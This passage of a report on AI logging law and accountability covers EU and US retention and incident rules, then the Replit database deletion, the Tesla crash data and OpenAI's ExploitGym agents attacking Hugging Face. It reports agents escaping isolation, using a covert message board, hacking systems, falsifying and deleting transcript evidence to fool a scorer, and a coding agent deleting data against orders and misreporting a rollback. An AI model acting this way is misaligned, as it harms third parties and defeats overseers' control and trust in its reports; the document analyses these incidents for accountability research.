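The GDPR also gives companies reasons to delete their logs. Its principle of data minimisation limits personal data to what is necessary for a purpose, and under its principle of storage limitation, companies should not keep data that identifies people for longer than that purpose requires. The trace of a loan application, for example, may contain the applicant's salary, details of a divorce and the names of other people.

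The AI Act doesn't fully resolve the conflict. Its six-month minimum applies unless other law provides otherwise, and Articles 19 and 26 both mention data-protection law in particular. datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* treats the six months as a baseline for planning. That seems sensible for high-risk systems, but it doesn't permit a company to keep every prompt for six months. The company still needs a reason to record each kind of personal data.

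The kettle shop's agent, by contrast, isn't high-risk, so the AI Act sets no minimum retention period. The only rule that applies to the conversation with the customer may be the GDPR, which pushes the shop to delete it. Accounting law will make the shop keep a record of the $4,800 payment for years, but not the order software's unlabelled total or the sentence in which the model misread it.

Even six months of log retention can be too short. If a lender refuses an application in January and deletes its log of the decision in July, an applicant who learns in September that her neighbours were treated better can no longer request the log. Regulation B requires American lenders to keep a consumer's application, and the information they used to evaluate it, for 25 months after notifying the consumer of the decision.

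Companies can reduce the conflict by keeping some parts of the record longer than others. They might keep the decision's inputs, the model version, the result and any approval for years, but delete the conversation after a few weeks. This works well for a scoring model, whose inputs fit in a table, but badly for an agent, because it makes its mistakes in the conversation. A company that kept a hash of the deleted conversation couldn't recover the text from it.

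Under Germany's road traffic law, data on whether a person or the automated car was driving must normally be deleted after six months, or after three years if there was an accident. An operator of AI agents could likewise keep records of disputed decisions for longer, provided that it learns of the dispute before the normal deletion date. The GDPR's right to erasure wouldn't prevent this, because it doesn't cover data that a company needs for legal claims.

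### American rules for AI developers and banks

The United States has no counterpart to the AI Act. Several states have passed laws regulating developers of the most powerful models, but these laws concern catastrophes more than individual decisions.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. One reportable incident is a model, outside a test, deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Developers could usually discover such deception only through records of the model's actions.

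New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the payments news site The Paypers, reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and that a first violation can cost up to $1 million. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

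Incident laws depend on monitoring, because a deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident never starts if nobody monitored the relevant runs. The gaps that Rein and Kaufman described at OpenAI show that this can happen even at a company with an elaborate monitor. Illinois's auditors could help if they check both the written policies and which runs are monitored.

None of these laws would help the kettle shop find out what happened to its refund, or give a refused applicant her reasons.

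Banks have more detailed rules for conventional models. In April 2026, three federal agencies replaced their main guidance on managing model risk, which dated from 2011. The Federal Reserve calls the new version SR 26-2, and the bank regulator OCC issued it as *Model Risk Management* (2026). It excludes generative and agentic AI because the OCC considers them "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a bank's statistical credit model but not an agent that does the same job with a language model.

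This exclusion is awkward because the agent is harder to validate. Other laws still apply, so a bank that uses an agent to refuse a loan must give the applicant accurate reasons. Charles River Associates' *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) reports that the agencies plan to ask the industry for information on generative and agentic AI.

### Trading records and vehicle recorders

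Financial markets have had precise logging rules for much longer. Ren and colleagues describe the EU rules known as RTS 6, which require investment firms to test trading algorithms before use, monitor them in real time and keep records of what they do. High-frequency trading firms must record every order immediately, in a prescribed format, and keep the records for five years. The format includes codes for the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision and for its execution. EU rules also require these firms' clocks to stay within 100 microseconds of universal time, so that investigators can put orders from different firms in sequence.

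US rules also require brokers to store electronic records either in a form that nobody can rewrite or with a time-stamped trail of every change, from which an examiner can recreate the original. Article 12 of the AI Act has no equivalent requirement.

For the invented Nvidia trade, such records would show exactly when the agent ordered 2,000 shares and which algorithm was responsible. They wouldn't contain the doctored headline or the belief the agent stored. If a vendor had replaced the model between the two orders, both orders might have the same algorithm code. The format works better for ordinary trading programs, whose rules a firm can look up in the source code.

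The rules for automated cars come closer to requiring a record of reasons. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver steering, requires a recorder that stores the date and time whenever the system switches on or off, begins an emergency manoeuvre or prompts the driver to take over. The recorder also stores the cause of each prompt, such as a system failure or an absent driver.

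The recorder can do this because engineers defined the possible causes in advance and wrote the software that chooses between them. The regulation was also mainly meant to establish whether the person or the car was driving. A loan agent, by contrast, doesn't choose its reason from a list of ten. A regulator could still require exact fields for the parts of the agent's work that ordinary software controls, such as the model version, the spending limit in force, each tool call with its arguments, and the name of anyone who approved it.

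### Are records enough to hold someone accountable?

There is a good case that records of what an AI system did are enough for accountability. Accountability means someone has to answer for a decision and put it right, which rarely depends on knowing what went on inside the decision-maker. Courts hold employers responsible for employees whose thoughts nobody can inspect. Ren and colleagues report that ESMA, the EU's markets supervisor, keeps investment firms fully responsible even for algorithms they buy from others. If the kettle shop's records show that its agent paid $4,800 against a $48 order, the shop's bank doesn't need an attribution graph to know who made the payment.

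Another advantage of records is that outsiders can check them, for example by comparing an agent's books with a broker's statement. An explanation of a model's motives is much harder to disprove, so a duty to provide one could reward companies for plausible stories.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* objects that ordinary logs miss what people did. It argues that many serious failures come from confusion over roles, delegation and oversight, so a log of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors is not enough for compliance where people and AI work together. This legal claim goes further than the wording of Article 12, which leaves the choice of events fairly open, but the practical point is sound. A log may show that an employee approved a refusal four seconds after it appeared on her screen, but not whether she understood it. Judging whether she had a fair chance to understand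 it also requires a record of what the screen displayed.

Discrimination is a more serious difficulty. A lender's refusal can be illegal if the applicant's sex or ethnicity influenced it, but an authentic trace does not establish whether it did. An authority would have to compare many applicants or rerun the application with that detail changed. Logs provide the data for both tests, but a law that requires only logging leaves the testing to whoever has the time and access.

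Lawmakers can deal with some missing explanations by changing who has to prove what. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If a defendant withholds relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but the case's technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Someone injured by an AI system may therefore win compensation even if nobody can say what the model computed. The directive covers injury, property damage and lost data, so it doesn't help someone who was wrongly refused a loan and wants to know what to change before applying again.

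## What have logs established after real incidents?

After an AI system does harm, the company that built or ran it usually has the best records. Everyone else must rely on what that company releases or find another copy, which affected what people could learn about a deleted database, a fatal car crash and the attack on Hugging Face. The EU's presumption against defendants who withhold evidence addresses this problem.

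### The deleted database

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. The agent deleted the app's live database, even though he had told it to make no more changes. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Lemkin asked the agent what had happened and posted its answers online.

Some of the agent's answers matched the record, including its statement that it had deleted the data without permission. But it also said that a rollback couldn't restore the data. Lemkin tried one and it worked, though a user who believed the agent would have given up. The agent said it had deleted the data because it panicked on seeing empty query results. Nobody could check this explanation, and there is little reason to believe it, since the model composed it after the event.

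Solozobov, who scored six trace formats on seven properties of a decision, applied the same test to this incident. He had no trace from Replit, so he reconstructed the event from the OECD's public register of AI incidents. His reconstruction has four parts: the user's prompt, the model's deliberation, the deletion command and the loss of the data. It scored 42.9%, the same as the weakest of the six formats. An outsider could establish the action and who was behind the run, and could partly establish the inputs and the state of the system afterwards. The policy that applied, the agent's authorisation and its reasoning were missing.

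Authorisation counts as missing even though Lemkin had forbidden changes, because an instruction typed into a chat is different from a permission that software enforces. The deletion went through, so the agent must have had technical access to the live database. The public record doesn't show who granted that access, or whether Replit had built anything to enforce a freeze. Replit's own logs might answer both questions, so the low score reflects only what outsiders could recover.

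Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones. This separation protects live data from an agent working on the app, even if the agent ignores instructions. Replit could make this change without knowing why the agent had ignored Lemkin.

### The crash data in Florida

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, missing records became part of the trial. One night in April 2019, a Tesla Model S drove through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her companion, Dillon Angulo. The driver, George McGee, was using Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot. He had his foot on the accelerator and had bent down to find a phone he had dropped.

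Within minutes of the crash, the car sent a "collision snapshot" with video and sensor data to Tesla's servers and deleted its own copy. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that Tesla had told the plaintiffs it didn't have this data. The plaintiffs then hired a hacker, who recovered it from a chip in the wrecked car. Tesla later acknowledged that the snapshot had been on its servers all along, but denied that it had meant to hide the data.

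The data helped the two sides reconstruct the last seconds before the crash, but they still disagreed about who was responsible. Tesla blamed McGee alone because he had overridden the car's cruise control by pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much. The jury could decide between these arguments without knowing what the software had computed internally.

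In August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, with Tesla responsible for about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla asked the judge to overturn the verdict, arguing among other things that suggestions of a cover-up had prejudiced the jury. The judge refused in February 2026. Tesla had already said it would appeal.

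Being the only party with the data helped Tesla while the plaintiffs were preparing their case, but probably hurt it in front of the jury. The plaintiffs were also lucky that the chip survived the crash. Otherwise, they might never have obtained the snapshot.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The investigators of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face had far more records than anyone could read. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a practice target through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret code. Mistakes in the test made this impossible for an estimated 30% to 40% of the targets. The agents should have been isolated from one another, but they set up a message board in a shared store of software packages.

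Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices and reported what they learned in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Their two main sets of records were about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and full written reasoning, and a copy of the message board, whose 1.2 million entries were mostly pieces of files.

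#### How complete were the records?

At first OpenAI supplied only about 285 transcripts, which its staff had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test whether these were enough, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace them to agents in the transcripts. They succeeded for only three of the 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the activity.

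OpenAI then provided nearly 1,200 transcripts, which it selected with a simple search for agents that had used the board. This time, the investigators could trace 99 out of 100 messages to an agent, and for 93 of them they found the exact action that had posted the message. They concluded that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Most of the rest was missing because some transcripts ended early or an agent's working environment had reset and wiped its recent history.

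The investigators discovered only on this last visit, from the additional transcripts, that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. Without the sampling test, they might have published an account that left this out, and readers would have had no way to notice the omission.

#### Sorting the activity of 1,200 agents

The investigators first used patterns in the text to sort the messages by type, such as questions, results and pieces of files. The transcripts were harder to sort because of their length. GPT-5.6 Sol searched all of them twelve times, each time for one kind of behavior, such as attacking Hugging Face or considering whether to warn a human, and rated each passage it found from 1 to 5. Other AI agents then read the highest-rated passages and a random selection, and the investigators checked some of this work by hand. One of these searches produced the figure of about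 700 attackers.

The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues estimated them from moments when an agent saw the current time, and checked the method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. The estimates let them follow discoveries from one agent to the next. One agent found working passwords for Hugging Face on 10 July and shared them. The next day, after the same agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, hundreds of others switched from their own projects to the attack.

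#### What did the agents want?

The transcripts suggest that many of the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how an automated scorer worked. They had read the scientific paper about ExploitGym, and believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had cheated. They already had the answers to the test, because they had worked out how to calculate the secret codes within hours of setting up the board. Early reports, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, instead described the agents as breaking in to steal solutions.

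OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have gotten perfect scores just by submitting the codes. An investigator with only a log of actions couldn't have discovered this mistaken belief, and might reasonably have assumed that the agents were looking for answers.

To estimate how common each motive was, an AI agent read the transcripts of 100 agents that had joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records, while 21 wanted to help their peers. The main motive seemed to be learning about the scorer for about 60 agents and finding solutions or records for about 30. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and they warn that these two motives were often hard to separate.

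Written reasoning can omit what influenced a model, but here the agents also stated their aims in messages to one another and acted on them. This makes the finding about the scorer fairly convincing, even though the percentages are rough. There is also good evidence that the agents knew they were breaking the rules. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. The search found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them alerted anyone.

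The evidence is weaker that agents rarely tried to deceive people, as opposed to automated checks. This conclusion rests mostly on not finding such plans in the agents' reasoning, and Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed some.

#### Could the agents have altered the evidence?

The agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts, so they worked hard to falsify them. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contain tool calls with fake results. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have printed "SPOOFTEST". All the fakes the investigators noticed were small, obvious tests like this, but they can't rule out more skilful ones, which would be harder to notice.

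The agents also tried to delete evidence from their transcripts. They edited some log files within their reach, but OpenAI had recorded the transcripts by a separate mechanism that these edits didn't affect. The message board was less secure, because agents had gained administrator rights on the system that hosted it by 19 July, and OpenAI made its copy of the messages on 20 July. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents changed the messages in any important way, but they can't rule it out. OpenAI could have avoided this doubt by continuously copying the messages to a place the agents couldn't reach.

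The investigators also had to trust GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did most of the reading. Sol had powered about 5% of the agents in the incident, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second reviewing agent suggested that the summary had overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change. The investigators found no case of Sol lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. They are less sure of their conclusions than they would be if the incident had been small enough for people to read all the logs.

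#### Who controlled the investigation?

OpenAI chose the dates the investigation could cover, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions. The questions did not cover how the behavior had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. OpenAI could also remove any information that wasn't already public. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but the private version of the report had over 100.

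Wijk and colleagues write that, apart from the removals they mention, OpenAI took out nothing important to their conclusions. METR took no payment, but it used OpenAI's models for free in the analysis. The investigators also admit that a concern not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting decisions.

In the LessWrong comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one reader argues against calling the investigation independent, since OpenAI could edit the result and decide whether to invite the investigators again. The commenter wants a neutral body to have the kind of access the NTSB has after plane crashes, by law if necessary. Another replies that OpenAI let the investigators come back twice for more data. Those visits made the account of the agents' behavior much more reliable, but the account still didn't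 cover OpenAI's own conduct.

### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored warning signs. The state accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its testing. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, the state wants a court order to stop the harm, the surrender of profits, and fines of $2,500 per violation.

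To show that the attack was foreseeable, California needs evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew and did, more than of what the agents were thinking. OpenAI has published some of this in a technical report:

- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the software store as a message board. The on-call team advised that the test could continue.
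- On 5 July, after the store had crashed, a second alert led staff to discover that agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI took it offline and fixed the weakness.
- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests.
- From 11 to 13 July, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.
- On 19 July, OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems, and the next day it connected this to the break-in.

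OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't understood the significance of the message board in early July. It concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. California can use this admission, but a court would still have to decide whether the two alerts about OpenAI's own network should have led the company to expect an attack on someone else's.

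Even the order of events remains in dispute. The complaint states that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company detected the activity itself and then told Hugging Face, which had publicly disclosed a break-in on 16 July. The agents' transcripts can't resolve this, but the two companies' emails probably could.

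California has had trouble getting more records. It subpoenaed OpenAI in September and, according to the complaint, received mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents. The state accuses the company of stonewalling its investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI denies being secretive. It points to the detailed technical and independent reports it has published, and says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

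Those disclosures have also given California material for its lawsuit against OpenAI. The state would have had less to quote if OpenAI had kept fewer transcripts and had not invited outsiders in. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news report, the complaint gives the same numbers as METR for the agents on the board and in the attack. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

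METR has proposed, according to The Decoder, that AI companies log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the results. If companies do this voluntarily, the most open ones take the greatest legal risk. A legal duty to keep and share the records would remove that disadvantage.

### Who gets the blame?

Detailed traces can shift blame onto the person closest to the machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator with little real control can similarly absorb the blame for an automated system's failure, protecting the system and the company behind it.

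Logs can make this worse because they cover some people's actions much better than others'. The Tesla recorded McGee's foot on the accelerator, but not the meetings in which the company decided where drivers could use Autopilot. A trace of the Replit session would include every instruction Lemkin typed, but not Replit's decision to give the agent access to the live database. At OpenAI, the people closest to the incident were the on-call staff who let the test continue on 27 June. A reader of the alert history could easily blame them, even though others had designed the test, connected the agents to a shared store and decided what to monitor.

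Better records can also shift blame from individuals to companies. McGee's mistakes were clear without the snapshot, and it was the plaintiffs who fought to get it. No one can say how much it influenced the jurors, but they assigned Tesla a third of the responsibility and all of the punitive damages. In the Replit case, the company's chief executive publicly took the blame even though a user had been directing the agent. California is suing OpenAI, not its on-call staff. Attorney General Rob Bonta also refused to blame the agents, saying, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, Wall Street Journal).

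OpenAI built the models, set up the test and ran the agents, so California doesn't have to divide responsibility between a provider and a deployer. In most incidents, responsibility is harder to assign. In the kettle refund, it depends on what the shop and its two suppliers agreed, which the trace doesn't record.

The reply to Elish's concern works only if someone also records the decisions of people further from the machine. If a clerk at the shop had approved the $4,800 refund, a fair reviewer would want to know how many refunds the clerk had to approve that hour and who had decided that the agent could prepare payments of any size. The shop would have to keep these records itself, because ordinary tracing software records only what the agent does.
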